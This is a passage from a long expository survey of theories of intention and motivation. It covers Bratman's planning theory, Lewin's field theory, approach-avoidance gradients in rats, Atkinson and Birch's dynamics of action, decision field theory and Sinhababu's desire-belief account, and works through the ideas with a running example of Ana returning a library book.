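Some news, such as the flooding of the library, means Ana has to reconsider her plan. If she learns instead that the fine is higher than she thought, she has even less reason to reconsider. Bratman is more interested in news that counts somewhat against a plan. For example, someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert might arrive to find that the tickets cost more than he expected, or that a string quartet is playing nearby.

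Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best so far. If the evidence changes, there is generally no reason to stick to the report. Bratman thinks this overlooks the effort of reopening the question. The theatregoer may have booked a table nearby and told a friend where to find him, and he would have to work all of that out again. If the quartet would be slightly better, but not by enough to justify the effort, it is reasonable for him to see the play, even though he would have chosen the quartet if he were deciding from scratch.

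A desire theorist can accept this much, since the trouble of rethinking is one more thing that people want to avoid. People usually rely on habit rather than calculate whether to reconsider, because calculating would take up the time they are trying to save. Bratman's more distinctive proposal is to judge these habits by how well they help people satisfy their rational desires in the long run. The benefits include having others willing to make plans with them, and being able to start a book without fearing that they will abandon it at the first difficulty. If a habit is good enough by this standard, it is reasonable to follow it and not reconsider, even when reconsidering would have turned out better.

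The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had objected to moral theories with the same two levels. If people keep promises because doing so generally has good results, it looks like "superstitious rule-worship" to keep one when they can see that breaking it would be better. Someone who sticks to a plan merely because sticking to plans is generally useful seems open to the same charge. Bratman therefore holds that someone must reconsider when it is obvious to her that doing so would be worthwhile and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement. She relies on her habits only when this is not obvious.

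Edward McClennen thought that Bratman's reasoning should lead Bratman further. He used a version of Gregory Kavka's puzzle in which a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make you ill but won't kill you. A machine tests whether you have the intention and are capable of acting on it, and if you pass, the money is in your account by morning. By the afternoon you will know whether you have been paid, so drinking can only make you sick. But you cannot pass the test if you are the kind of person who would then refuse to drink. McClennen recommends being a "resolute chooser", who forms the intention, drinks the toxin and gets the money. He sees this as coordination between a person's evening self and her afternoon self, the kind of benefit Bratman himself appeals to.

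Bratman agrees that such coordination matters but would not drink. In the afternoon, drinking is obviously the worse option, so his restriction applies. He allows that the designer of an artificial planner might do without the restriction, because a designer can choose whichever habits work best overall, whereas a reflective person has to justify both the habit and the act to herself. DeHelian and McClennen deny that McClennen defended the unrestricted view. They argue that Bratman could accept their alternative, which requires no separate standards for people and machines, without giving up anything central to his theory.

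McClennen's strongest point is that his resolute chooser ends up a million dollars richer. But the puzzle depends on a payment for *having* an intention, whatever one does later. By contrast, Ana gains nothing from intending to return the book unless she returns it. So the puzzle matters much more for what rationality is than for how firmly people should hold ordinary plans.

### Could these be demands on belief?

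Beliefs should be consistent with one another too. Harman, David Velleman and Kieran Setiya have used this to argue that the demands on intentions derive from demands on beliefs. Harman started from the idea that someone who intends to do something thinks, at least roughly, that he is going to do it. Millgram, reviewing Bratman's essays in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), illustrates this with a man who says that his retirement is taken care of because he plans to win the lottery. The remark is a joke because nobody can count on winning the way people count on doing what they intend. H. P. Grice similarly noted that it is odd to say "I intend to go to the concert, but I may not go."

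Suppose Ana's intention to arrive by noon involves believing that she will. At 11:40, she believes that she will arrive by noon only if she starts walking, and she believes that she is not going to walk. Her three beliefs cannot all be true. If this inconsistency is her whole mistake, we don't need a separate demand for means-end coherence.

The forgetful cyclist is a problem for this argument, because he intends to stop at the bookshop without believing that he will. Requiring only a belief that success is more likely than not would prevent intentions from combining into plans as they should. If Ana has an independent 60 per cent chance of carrying out each of two intentions, she has only a 36 per cent chance of carrying out both. She could rationally have each intention but not the intention to do both. Bratman made this point in 1984 against a weakened version of Grice's theory.

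R. Jay Wallace's version relies on an even weaker belief, that what one intends is possible. Brunero sets out its steps in *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency*. One can want global warming to end immediately, but one cannot intend it, because one believes it is impossible. So Ana, who intends to arrive by noon, believes that she can. She also believes that this is possible only if she intends to walk. If she is "minimally self-aware", she knows that she does not intend to walk. Her beliefs again conflict, even if she does not believe that she will succeed.

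Bratman's main reply concerns the condition about self-awareness, because people can be wrong about their own intentions. Suppose Ana thinks she has decided to walk but has only pictured herself walking, and she stays on the bench. Her beliefs are consistent, though one is false. Bratman would still call her irrational, because her plan lacks a step she believes necessary. If he is right, contradictory beliefs explain why leaving out the means is irrational for people who know their own minds, but they do not explain every case.

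### Could there be no separate demand?

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, denied that taking the means to one's ends involves a distinctive form of rationality. *Comment on Raz* (Wallace 2005) summarises his view: a reason to pursue an end is already a reason to do what would help to achieve it. There are also dispositions that help people achieve what they set out to do. Raz gave the example of a teacher, quoted in the blog post *Instrumental Rationality* (2007). If the teacher believes he ought to care about how well he teaches but doesn't care, he is weak in adopting ends. If he does care and believes that detailed comments on essays are essential, but doesn't write them, he is weak in taking means. Raz saw the same weakness in both cases.

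This account works well when one end is clearly better supported than the others, but it is less convincing when someone has chosen between equally good ends. White (2020), in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, argues that accounts which derive reasons for means directly from reasons for ends have unacceptable implications in such cases. The traveller who chose Daytona Beach over Poughkeepsie had equal reason to go to either town, so on these accounts she would seem to have equal reason to book a hotel in either, even after choosing Daytona Beach.

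If her decision gave her a new reason, people could create reasons for foolish acts simply by deciding on them. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping objection. For example, if Ana intended to walk to the library backwards, she would have a reason to buy a mirror. Bratman's framework reasons are meant to avoid this problem. Deciding on Daytona Beach makes hotels there relevant without making it a better place for a holiday.

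Niko Kolodny raises a broader doubt in *Why Be Rational* (2005), where he argues that there is no general reason to comply with requirements of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes whether someone has reason to hold an attitude from whether the attitude coheres with her others. Kolodny would say that Ana's feeling that she must walk comes from her belief that she has good reason to get to the library. Elsewhere he asked why anyone should care about "psychic tidiness" for its own sake.

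One can accept part of Kolodny's view and still keep the demand for means-end coherence. *Instrumental Rationality: The Normativity of Means-Ends Coherence* defends it as a genuine requirement of rationality but denies that people always ought to meet it. The paper suggests that the requirement may come from an aim built into intention, as the aim of truth explains some requirements on belief. Lee takes the more radical view that the demands describe how intentions work and are not norms at all. Lee claims that beliefs and intentions always cohere when they are active in someone's thought or action. If so, Ana on the bench cannot have her goal, her belief about walking and her refusal all actively in mind at once. Lee's claim seems too strong for people who dither knowing full well that time is running out, unless dithering means that they keep losing track of the goal.

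### Governing oneself

Bratman came to think that the general usefulness of planning could not justify the demands on each occasion. To supplement that justification, he later argued in *Rational Planning Agency* that the demands track conditions of a planning agent's self-governance, both at a given moment and over time. If Ana intends to arrive by noon but refuses to do what she believes this requires, there is no clear answer to where she stands. On this account, each failure of coherence undermines her self-governance, whatever the usual benefits of planning.

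Applied to choices over time, the argument leads to what Bratman calls a modest plan conservatism. An example from Sartre, which Bratman cites, suggests why. A young man must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and neither choice is clearly better. If he decides to stay, leaves the next week and then comes back, each choice might be defensible, but he would hardly be directing his own life. Bratman rejects Sartre's view that a past resolution has no power over the present.

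Millgram raises two difficulties for the argument that people should plan because they have self-governance as an end and planning is a means to it. First, it will not persuade someone like Raz, who doubts that having an end gives a person a reason to take the means. Millgram thinks Bratman does better to claim that without coherent plans there is no fact about what a planning agent has concluded, and so nothing to call rational or irrational. Second, Millgram doubts that most people care so much about governing themselves, since they enjoy stories about being swept away by passion, have children, and use their phones to rearrange lunch at the last minute.

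He also describes a battalion commander acting on orders. The commander is not governing his own life, yet if he plans an attack and neglects the means of carrying it out, he makes the same mistake as anyone else who does this. Bratman limits part of his discussion to people who care about self-governance, which leaves the commander's irrationality unexplained. One could answer that even he must govern his own conduct within his orders, though this makes self-governance a much thinner ideal than running one's own life. Lisa Bastian's *The Normativity of Rationality* (2025) proposes an imperfect duty to be coherent. Imperfect duties traditionally leave people some latitude about when to act on them, so a lapse in a plan might not always violate a duty to be coherent.

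## How do force and vector models explain what people do?

A force model has to explain Ana's trip to the library without appealing to any demands of rationality. It is meant to predict what she will do and, in later versions, when she will do it.

### Lewin's field

Kurt Lewin started from a person's situation as it exists for her, which he called her life space. It includes the person and the parts of her surroundings that affect her. If Ana passes a café and it doesn't affect her at all, it is not part of her life space. Something that attracts her has a positive valence, and something that repels her has a negative one. A force is a tendency to change, with a strength and a direction, at a given point in the life space. In the papers collected in *Field Theory in Social Science* (1951), Lewin described a goal as a field of forces that all point to the same region. If that region is the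 library, the force on Ana is towards it wherever she is. An aversion is a field in which all the forces point away from a region.

A need such as hunger puts part of a person in a state of tension until she satisfies it. Lewin thought that an intention works the same way and called it a quasi-need. In his 1926 example, someone puts a letter in her pocket, intending to post it. The first postbox she sees prompts her to post the letter, but the second has no effect on her. If the intention were a learned association between postboxes and posting, using it once should have strengthened it, and the second postbox should have prompted her even more. Lewin argued that posting the letter had discharged the tension. His students tested the claim by interrupting people's tasks and seeing which ones they later remembered or resumed.

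A tension has no direction of its own. According to the encyclopedia article *Field Theory*, a tension produces a goal only if the person sees some way to reduce it. Ana's intention to return the book can therefore last all night without pulling her anywhere, then start to pull when she sees that the library is open. The strength of the pull depends on the valence of the goal and her psychological distance from it.

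The direction of a force is psychological too. Lewin imagined a child who sees a toy behind a U-shaped barrier. A one-year-old pushes at the barrier, because stepping back from it means going away from the toy. A five-year-old walks round it. She sees stepping back as the start of a path to the toy, so for her it is a step towards the toy. In the same way, Ana is heading for the library when she walks to a bus stop in the opposite direction.

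This is a sensible answer to the objection that forces can't explain detours, but it makes the force model more complicated. The two children may want the toy equally. They behave differently because the older one represents a route with steps in order, which is much of what a plan theorist would put in a plan. Lewin needed that structure to specify the force's direction.

### Competing pulls and combined pulls

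The simple force model, on which people act on their strongest desire, is a scalar model because it uses strengths without directions. A vector model can give a different result for the same desires. Suppose the library is due north of Ana, the café is the same distance due east, and each pulls her with a strength of 3. On the scalar model, the two desires are tied, and the smell of coffee could break the tie. On the vector model, the two pulls combine into a single pull of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2, towards the north-east. This combined pull is stronger than either pull alone and points between the two buildings.

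If Ana follows it, she reaches the spot halfway between the library and the café, where the pulls cancel out. Robots steered by simulated force fields can stall at such points. In Lewin's theory, a person can escape because a goal's pull gets stronger as the person gets nearer to it. For example, if each pull is 10 divided by the distance in metres, and Ana is midway between two goals ten metres apart, each pull has a strength of 2. If she drifts a metre towards the café, its pull rises to 2.5 and the library's falls to about 1.7, so she keeps going. The balance between two attractive goals is therefore unstable, and people should not stay in it for long.

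A compromise direction makes sense for someone walking across a square, but a person with job offers in Leeds and Lisbon can't accept a job halfway between them. When the options exclude each other, a vector model needs a further rule to get from the resultant to one of them. The rule could pick the option closest to the resultant's direction, but this fails when two pulls are equal, and it can give absurd results. If there were a shoe shop to the north-east, Ana would go there even if she didn't want shoes. Alternatively, the rule could compare the strengths and ignore the directions, but then the model is scalar again.

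Adding two pulls a and b also requires knowing the angle θ between them, since the size of the resultant is √(a² + b² + 2ab cos θ). The streets determine the angle between the library and the café, but it is not obvious what would determine the angle between taking a job and staying put. Lewin tried to develop a geometry of the life space in which paths define directions, but according to *Field Theory*, he never made it mathematically adequate. He admitted in *Principles of Topological Psychology* (1936) that the book did not yet contain his "vector psychology", which would need more elaborate mathematics. In a 1940 paper, he wrote that the general laws for adding forces were still unknown.

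Vectors explain some things that a list of strengths leaves out. Lewin's best example is a child threatened with punishment unless he does a disagreeable task. The task repels him from one side and the punishment from the other. If he is slightly off the straight line between them, each pushes him partly along the line and partly sideways. The pushes along the line cancel and the sideways pushes add up, so he is driven out of the situation. On Lewin's account, a threat therefore works only if the adult also keeps him from leaving. Two attractive goals produce no such outward force. A scalar model can predict that the child will run away only if its list of options already includes running away, with its own strength.

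Lewin also used opposed forces to explain why a person in conflict is upset. Two opposite pulls of 1 cancel out, and so do two of 10, but the person between the stronger pulls is under more emotional tension. Her restless movements should run across the line of the pull rather than along it. Lewin reported that a child of eighteen months who could not reach a toy inside a circular barrier kept circling it. This fits the prediction well, although a child looking for a gap in the barrier would do the same.

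### Rats in a harness

Goals often attract and repel at once. Lewin described a three-year-old at the seaside who wants to grab a toy swan from the waves. Far from the water, the swan attracts him more than the waves repel him, so he approaches. As he gets closer, the repulsion grows faster than the attraction until it is the stronger force, and he retreats. He wavers around the point where the two forces are equal.

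Neal Miller, not the Miller who co-wrote *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, studied such conflicts in rats. According to the biographical entry *Miller, Neal Elgar*, he trained hungry rats to run down an alley for food, then shocked them at the food. On later trials they stopped partway, and farther from the food if the shock had been stronger. In *Experimental Studies of Conflict Behavior* (1944), Miller explained this with two gradients. The tendencies to approach and to avoid the goal both grow as the animal nears it, but avoidance grows more steeply. Hunger raises the whole approach gradient, and fear raises the whole avoidance gradient. When the two tendencies conflict, the animal follows the stronger one.

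Judson Brown (1948), in *Gradients of Approach and Avoidance Responses and Their Relation to Level of Motivation*, measured the tendencies to approach and to avoid separately. He trained some rats to run to food at one end of a two-metre alley and shocked others at that end. Each rat wore a harness attached to a spring. Brown briefly held the rat back, either near that end or far from it, and recorded how hard it pulled.

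| Rats | Pull 30 cm from the goal | Pull 170 cm from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry, pulling towards food | about 57 g | about 41 g |
| Strongly shocked, pulling away | about 198 g | about 2 g |

Straight lines drawn through these figures cross about 140 cm from the goal, where the pull in each direction is some 44 grams. A rat this hungry and this frightened should stop there. If more hunger added 40 grams to the approach pull at every distance, the rat should come to within about 109 cm, where each pull would be 88 grams and the strain twice as great. *Field Theory* concludes more generally that signs of strong fear can be evidence of strong desire, since only a strong desire would bring someone close enough to be that frightened.

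The calculation assumes that the pulls of different rats can be combined and that two points are enough to determine a gradient. Avoidance also does not always have the steeper slope. Eliot Hearst (1960) trained monkeys to respond for food and to avoid shock in the presence of the same light. When he changed the light's brightness, the monkeys' avoidance fell off less than their responding for food, the reverse of the pattern in Brown's alley. One explanation for the rats' steeper avoidance slope is that a rat carries its hunger with it, whereas its fear depends on cues at the place where it was shocked. If so, the slopes depend on the cues rather than on a fixed property of avoidance.

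Results from Brown's alley cannot distinguish between scalar and vector models, because the alley has only one dimension. When two pulls oppose each other along a line, their sum always points in the direction of the stronger pull.

### Changing activity without deciding to

Miller's rats have one goal and one fear. In *The Dynamics of Action* (1970), John Atkinson and David Birch considered an ordinary day, in which a person does one thing after another. They assumed that she is always doing something already, so they asked why she changes from one activity to another.

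Each activity has a tendency T, the strength of her inclination to do it. Cues such as the smell of coffee make T grow at a rate F, which they called the instigating force. Doing the activity uses T up, in proportion to how strong it is. So while she is doing it,

dT/dt = F − cT,

and while she is not,

dT/dt = F.

The constant c measures how satisfying the activity is. At any moment she does whichever activity has the largest T. When she keeps at one activity, its T settles at F/c, where growth and consumption are equal.

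Suppose Ana is reading at the bus stop, with F = 2 and c = 0.5, so her tendency to read rests at 4. She smells coffee, and her tendency to go and get some grows from 0 at 1.5 a minute. After about 2.7 minutes it passes 4, and she gets up. She has not planned to stop reading or decided that coffee is better. Reading has not become less attractive, since her tendency to read stayed at 4.

Atkinson and Birch also allowed for resistance, which they called negaction. It works against T, builds up from discouraging cues, and wears away as the person overcomes it. Suppose the café's prices produce resistance that grows at a rate of 1 a minute minus half its current size. It levels off at 2, so Ana still gets up, but later, after about 3.8 minutes.

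The equations make an implausible prediction just after she gets up. She is no longer reading, so her tendency to read grows at 2 a minute, while her tendency to get coffee can now grow at no more than 1.5. The tendency to read is immediately stronger again, so she sits back down on the bench. A moment later the tendency to get coffee is stronger, so the bare model predicts that she will keep standing up and sitting down.

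The theory avoids this with extra assumptions. An activity may take time to start satisfying the person, and while she does it she meets more cues for it and fewer for its rival. If Ana shuts her book and the force to read drops to 0.5, and going for coffee has a c of 0.2, then coffee stays ahead for about three and a half minutes before reading overtakes it. William Revelle later rewrote the theory so that activities inhibit one another, which has a similar effect. Bratman's planning theory explains such persistence by saying that Ana has settled on what to do. In this theory, her persistence depends on what she can see and smell, and she would lose it if someone opened the book in front of her.

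Much of the evidence for the theory is indirect. Psychologists have long measured motives such as the need for achievement by asking people to make up stories about a series of pictures. A person's scores vary so much from picture to picture that the test looks unreliable, yet the totals predict behaviour. Atkinson and Birch's theory predicts this variation, because writing about achievement uses up some of the tendency to write about it again. Jonas Lang (2014) fitted a model with this effect to stories collected in the 1950s. Data simulated from the fitted model had the same low consistency across pictures, even though the underlying motives were measured fairly reliably. This supports the idea that expressing a motive weakens it for a while, but it does not test whether people change activities when the equations predict they will.

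### Deliberation as a fluctuating balance

Lewin thought that someone making a choice alternates between imagining herself in one future and in the other, and that she has decided when one of them becomes permanently dominant. He cited evidence that people take longer to choose when the opposed forces are closer to equal, and longer to choose between two bad options than between two good ones. But he did not explain why the alternation stops, as his theory should.

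Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend (1993), in *Decision Field Theory*, supplied a mechanism. A person's preference P moves up or down at each moment according to what she happens to be thinking about:

P(next) = (1 − s)P(now) + V.

V is how strongly the current thought favours one option over the other, and s is the rate at which earlier thoughts fade. When P reaches the threshold for either option, she chooses that option and stops deliberating.

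Ana is at the café door with s = 0. A thought of the fine moves her 2 units towards the library, and a thought of the warm seat moves her 1 unit towards the café. The two thoughts are equally likely at each moment. If the threshold is 2 units, she goes into the café about 29 per cent of the time, because two thoughts of the warm seat in a row are enough. If it is 4 units, she goes in only about 13 per cent of the time. Her desires are the same in both cases, but with the higher threshold she lets her thoughts run longer before acting.

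Decision field theory can explain why Ana chooses differently when she is hurried, even if her desires stay the same. A model on which she always does what she most wants has difficulty with such variation, because it must suppose that her desires changed from one morning to the next. Busemeyer and Townsend also included Miller's gradients in their theory. As a person leans towards a bad option, its drawbacks weigh more heavily and push her back, which explains why choices between two bad options are slow.

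Decision field theory has done fairly well in direct tests. Nicolas Berkowitsch, Benjamin Scheibehenne and Jörg Rieskamp (2014) compared a version for several options with two standard statistical models of choice, using people's repeated choices among consumer products with several attributes. In one study, all the models predicted the choices equally well. In another, the researchers designed the sets of products so that the models would make different predictions, and decision field theory predicted better. Its advantage came from cases where adding another product changed people's preference between the others, which happens if people compare options with one another instead of evaluating each separately.

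Timothy Ballard and colleagues (2016) combined the theory with a model of how people divide their time between goals. Participants pursued two goals at once, each of which was either to reach a target or to avoid one. As the model predicted, people with one goal of each kind shifted their effort from reaching one target to avoiding the other. The experimenters assigned the goals, so the experiment shows that a fluctuating balance can explain how people move between things they are already set on doing, but it doesn't show how they came to be set on them.

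In *The Energetics of Motivated Cognition*, Arie Kruglanski and colleagues (2012) returned to Lewin's vocabulary to explain mental effort. A driving force pushes someone to think a matter through, and a restraining force, made up of the difficulty of the task, competing goals and the wish to save energy, opposes it. They distinguish the effort a person is prepared to make from the effort she makes. If Ana is willing to put 10 units of effort into working out a new bus timetable and it demands 6, she puts in 6. If it demands 12, she gives up. Effort therefore rises with difficulty until the task demands more than she is willing to give, and then drops. A weak effort may mean either that the matter is unimportant to her or that it is easy. Most of their support comes from reinterpreting earlier experiments on judgement and self-control, so it shows that the theory applies widely more than that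 it can predict results.

In all these models, the force acts on a person's choices or thoughts. Some theories of bodily movement go further and make the intention a term in the equations of motion.

### Does "strongest" mean more than "acted on"?

If Ana goes into the café, a force theorist will say that coffee had the stronger pull, but his only evidence for this may be that she went in. Thomas Reid raised this problem in *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788). He argued that if the strongest motive is by definition the one that prevails, then "the strongest motive prevails" is true but tells us nothing. If strength means something else, such as the weight of the reasons behind a motive, then people often act against their strongest motive. Irving Thalberg returned to the problem in *Questions about Motivational Strength* (1985), where he asked what people mean when they call one desire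 stronger than another.

In *Motivational Strength* (1998), Alfred Mele replied that a desire has its strength before anyone acts on it, presumably because of the state of the person's brain. Similarly, a glass is fragile while it sits on the shelf, and people can learn what makes it fragile without breaking it. On this view, the claim that people do what they most strongly want could turn out to be false. Ana's desire for coffee might be her strongest desire at the door, and she might still walk on because a friend called her name and she forgot about the coffee. Someone defending the claim then has to say when it holds, for instance only when nothing distracts the person, and those conditions can be tested.

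Mele's reply shows that the notion of strength makes sense, but not how to find out how strong a desire is. The force theorist needs a way to measure strength that does not rely on the action he wants to explain. Physicists face a similar demand. They can calculate a force from the acceleration it produces, but they can also measure it by the stretch of a spring, and the two results have to agree.

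Lewin's definitions leave his theory open to the charge that it can't be tested. In *Field Theory in Social Science* he wrote that there is a resultant force if and only if there is movement or a change in how the person sees the situation. The testable part of the theory is the further claim that the force depends on valence and distance, and the evidence for that was mixed. Sara Fajans found that young children tried for longer to reach a goal when it was closer. Rats sometimes ran faster as they approached a goal, but nursery-school children pulling a marble towards themselves showed no consistent change of speed, and both rats and children slowed down just before the end. Lewin explained the slowing by saying that someone who is sure of the goal is psychologically already there, so the force towards it has gone. That may be right, but if psychological distance can be adjusted afterwards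 to match the speed, no speed could count against the theory.

Brown's harness meets the demand much better. He measured the pull towards food in rats that had no reason to fear it, and the pull away in rats that had never been fed there. Together, these measurements predict where a rat with both motives should stop, and an experimenter can test the prediction by putting such a rat in the alley. If the rat ran straight to the food or never left the start, the theory of gradients would be wrong about it. Berkowitsch and colleagues' test is similar for people, since researchers can estimate the strengths from some choices and use them to predict others. In both cases researchers still infer the strengths from behaviour, but not from the behaviour they are trying to explain.

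A force theorist can explain away a failed prediction by saying that a desire grew or shrank between the measurement and the action. Desires do change quickly, so this excuse is often plausible, but it makes the claim untestable again unless the theorist fixed a rule for the change beforehand. Atkinson and Birch's equations provide such a rule, and with Ana's numbers they predict that she will leave her book after about 2.7 minutes. If she is still reading after five minutes, the theorist can't say that reading must have been the stronger tendency, because the equations had already put coffee at 7.5 and reading at 4.

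## Can desires of different strengths do the work of intentions?

Force models predict which of Ana's desires will determine what she does, but at breakfast she already intends to return her book, before any of these desires has led her to do anything about it. Sinhababu (2013) argues in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* that her desire to return the book can itself be the intention, as long as it is connected to her beliefs in the right way. If he is right, people do not have the separate state of being settled that Bratman's planning theory attributes to them.

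### A desire, a belief and a readiness to act

On Sinhababu's account, a person intends that something happen if three conditions hold for some behaviour and some situation:

1. She desires that it happen.
2. She believes that the situation will arise, and that behaving in that way in the situation would make what she desires more likely.
3. If she came to believe that the situation had arisen, the desire and the belief would move her to start behaving that way, without further practical reasoning.

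Ana wants the book back before noon. She believes that a bus will come and that boarding it would make getting the book back in time more likely. If she believed that the bus was in front of her, she would get on without thinking it over. Her desire is therefore an intention. Sinhababu identifies the intention with the desire itself and treats the other two conditions as background, though he says his arguments also work if the belief is part of the intention. He makes this claim only about human intentions, and accepts that people could build artificial agents that fit Bratman's account, with intentions that are not made of desires and beliefs.

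The second condition requires only that the action make the outcome more likely. A basketball player who throws from beyond the halfway line as time runs out therefore intends the ball to go in, although he knows it probably won't.

On this account, motivational force is the strength of a desire multiplied by how much an action would raise the probability of satisfying it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana's desire to return the book on time has a strength of 10 and her desire for coffee has a strength of 6. If she does nothing, she will satisfy neither.

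| Option | Strength of desire | Rise in probability | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the bus at 11:30 | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Walk at 11:30 | 10 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Keep waiting at 11:40 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Walk at 11:40 | 10 | 0.7 | 7 |
| Go into the café at either time | 6 | 1.0 | 6 |

At 11:30 she waits for the bus, and at 11:40 she starts walking because she has lost confidence in the bus. Her desires have not changed. If the smell of coffee raised her desire for a cup to 8, she would still wait for the bus at 11:30, but at 11:40 she would go into the café. In this scalar model, beliefs determine how much of a desire's strength goes into each option.

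The account also yields a hierarchy. Ana wants to return the book, so she wants to be at the library, so she wants to ride the bus, so she wants to get to the stop. Each step makes the next one towards the goal more likely. She intends every step because she desires it as a means and is ready to act on it. Sinhababu (2018), in *Précis of Humean Nature*, adds that a desire for a means goes away when reasoning no longer connects the means to the end, as would happen if Ana learned that the bus no longer went to the library. The desires for means add no force of their own, because otherwise a journey with six steps would attract her more than the same journey with two.

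This hierarchy looks much like the tree in a plan model, but its structure comes from Ana's beliefs about what leads to what. It fits less well with plans that are mostly blank. Sinhababu allows that a student may intend to do something, someday, about global poverty without knowing what. Yet the third condition depends on what the student would start doing, without further reasoning, if he believed the day had come. Tolvanen (2019) raises the same difficulty in a master's thesis on the debate, *Intentions in tension*, with the example of a teenager who intends to be an astronaut. If she believed she was already an adult, she might not start doing anything in particular, because she was counting on working out the steps later.

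Conditional intentions differ from ordinary ones in the second condition. If Ana thinks the bus may be late but does not believe it will be, and she meets the other conditions, she has a conditional intention to walk. Unlike Bratman's rule, this account does not count the intention as realised if she would have gone to the café instead. This is because if her desire for coffee is already stronger than her desire to walk, she never had the intention to walk.

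A weakness of the third condition is that coming to believe something can change what a person wants. Tolvanen discusses a case, based on Alfred Mele's work, of someone who wants to touch a pet snake but doesn't realise how much she fears snakes. If she believed there was a snake in front of her, she would be too terrified to reach out. So she fails the third condition, though she seems to have intended to touch the snake. Sinhababu admits in a note that he does not know how to rephrase the condition to avoid this kind of problem without changing what it implies in other cases.

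### Does the strongest desire settle the matter?

Bratman challenged desire-belief accounts to explain why intentions control conduct, have inertia, and serve as inputs to further reasoning. On control, he objected that someone's strongest desire might be to go to the library at noon, yet at noon she might still be wondering whether to go. Sinhababu replies that this counts only against the view that a strong desire is enough for an intention, and that a desire combined with a belief about means does move people to act. Tolvanen thinks the reply misreads Bratman, who held that someone could still wonder whether to go even if she also believed she would.

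The third condition deals with the person still wondering at noon. She would not act without further reasoning, so she does not yet intend to go. But the account then needs an explanation of what makes a person ready to act without further reasoning. If the explanation is only that one desire is the strongest, another of Mele's cases is a problem. Alan is strongly motivated to humiliate Carl at a party that evening and expects to do so, but in the morning he decides to resist the urge. Suppose he would start insulting Carl if he believed the party had begun. By the three conditions, he still intends to humiliate Carl, although he has just decided against it.

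Tolvanen suggests that Alan may not have formed an intention to resist, just as a smoker may announce that he is quitting without intending to quit. Alternatively, Alan may have two conflicting intentions, one to humiliate Carl and one to stop himself. Each description fits some people. But many people who decide to resist a temptation would say that they have stopped intending to give in, even if they expect to fail. Sinhababu has to say that they are mistaken.

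### Why people rarely reopen a decision

Sinhababu divides the inertia of intentions into two phenomena. One is that people don't constantly reconsider what they intend. He thinks this needs little explanation, because people don't constantly reconsider their beliefs either. He thinks we should instead explain why they sometimes do reconsider, and his answer is that some desires are less stable than others. A hungry man who intends to eat three pies in a contest may change his mind after the first, because eating it has weakened his desire. Nancy Pelosi's intention to establish universal health care survived many setbacks because her desire for it didn't depend on her appetite or on what was in front of her.

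This explains differences between intentions that Bratman's theory does not obviously predict. Tolvanen objects that it makes intentions too fragile, since a person loses an intention as soon as her desire would no longer be strong enough to move her. With the numbers above, Ana's desire to walk at 11:40 is only 1 point stronger than her desire for coffee. If her desire for coffee rises to 8 for a moment and falls back to 6, she loses her intention to walk and then regains it. Bratman would say that she had the intention throughout and felt tempted.

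Michael Ridge had earlier tried to build stability into a desire-belief account, in *Humean Intentions* (1998). On his definition, as Tolvanen quotes it, a person intends to do something if she desires to do it, does not believe that it is beyond her control, desires no competing option as much, and desires not to deliberate further about it unless new, relevant information comes to light. The last desire is Ridge's substitute for Bratman's state of being settled.

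Sinhababu objects that a desire draws attention to whatever might satisfy or frustrate it. If Ana wanted to stop deliberating, she would watch herself for signs of deliberation and look for ways to prevent it. People do this occasionally, when time is short and they are annoyed with themselves for dithering, but they usually stop deliberating without this effort. Under Ridge's condition, people who have made up their minds but have nothing better to do than keep thinking about it would also have no intention, because they have no desire to stop.

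Ridge could reply that he uses "desire" in a much weaker sense. On his definition, someone has a desire if she is disposed to take the means she believes necessary, or if she is disposed to be pleased when she comes to believe she has what she wants. Such a desire need not make Ana monitor herself. But Tolvanen points out that being pleased to have stopped deliberating is very different from stopping. If Ridge requires a disposition that actually stops her, his account becomes harder to distinguish from Bratman's, because Bratman also describes intentions in terms of such dispositions.

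### How one intention excludes another

The other part of inertia is that intentions usually keep people from forming conflicting ones. Sinhababu explains this through people's beliefs about what they will do. In his example, Mike believes at eight in the morning that by noon he will have formed an intention to go to the library and will go. He has no wish to go now, but he still won't plan to be anywhere else at noon. His belief prevents such plans, just as the belief that he won't be Pope at noon prevents him from planning to issue a papal bull then. People who already intend to do something generally believe that they will do it, so the same explanation applies to them.

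King (2018), in *The Mechanics and Psychology of Practical Reasoning*, objects that people do not expect to succeed when they intend something improbable. The basketball player doesn't believe that his long shot will go in, so no belief about success prevents him from also intending to miss by exactly six inches to the left. To repair the account, King suggests that the player also intends to *try* to score and believes that he will try, and that this belief rules out an attempt to miss.

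King's repair works for the basketball player but not for Bratman's forgetful cyclist, who doesn't believe that he will even try to stop at the bookshop. Yet he would normally avoid promising to be across town at the same time. Perhaps he believes that he will stop if he remembers, and this conditional belief rules out the conflicting promise. That may be enough, but the explanation now requires people to have the right conditional belief whenever they are unsure what they will do.

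### From wanting an end to working out the means

Sinhababu again uses attention to explain why intentions lead to further reasoning. *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (Sinhababu, 2009) describes a hungry person who walks into a kitchen and notices the coconut cream pie rather than the hum of the refrigerator. Similarly, Ana's desire to get to the library makes her notice the bus timetable. She then wants to catch a particular bus because she wants to reach the library and believes this bus will take her there.

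His later version of the account makes this process explicit by requiring that the desire and the belief be "combined". King compares this explanation to saying that two magnets snap together whenever they are close enough, without saying why. King also notices that combining has different results. It produces a new desire when Ana reasons about means, but when she forms an intention it produces no new state, and the old desire counts as an intention from then on.

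Attention explains fairly well why people think about means, but it does not distinguish intending from wanting. In Sinhababu's own example, partisans on election night work out how many votes their side still needs and where those votes could come from, although voting has ended and they can no longer affect the result. They reason this way because of a strong desire, without any intention. Someone who has decided to renew his passport, on the other hand, may work out the steps with very little enthusiasm. Bratman can explain this second case easily, since on his view someone who intends an end needs to work out the means, however weak the desire.

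### Evenly matched routes

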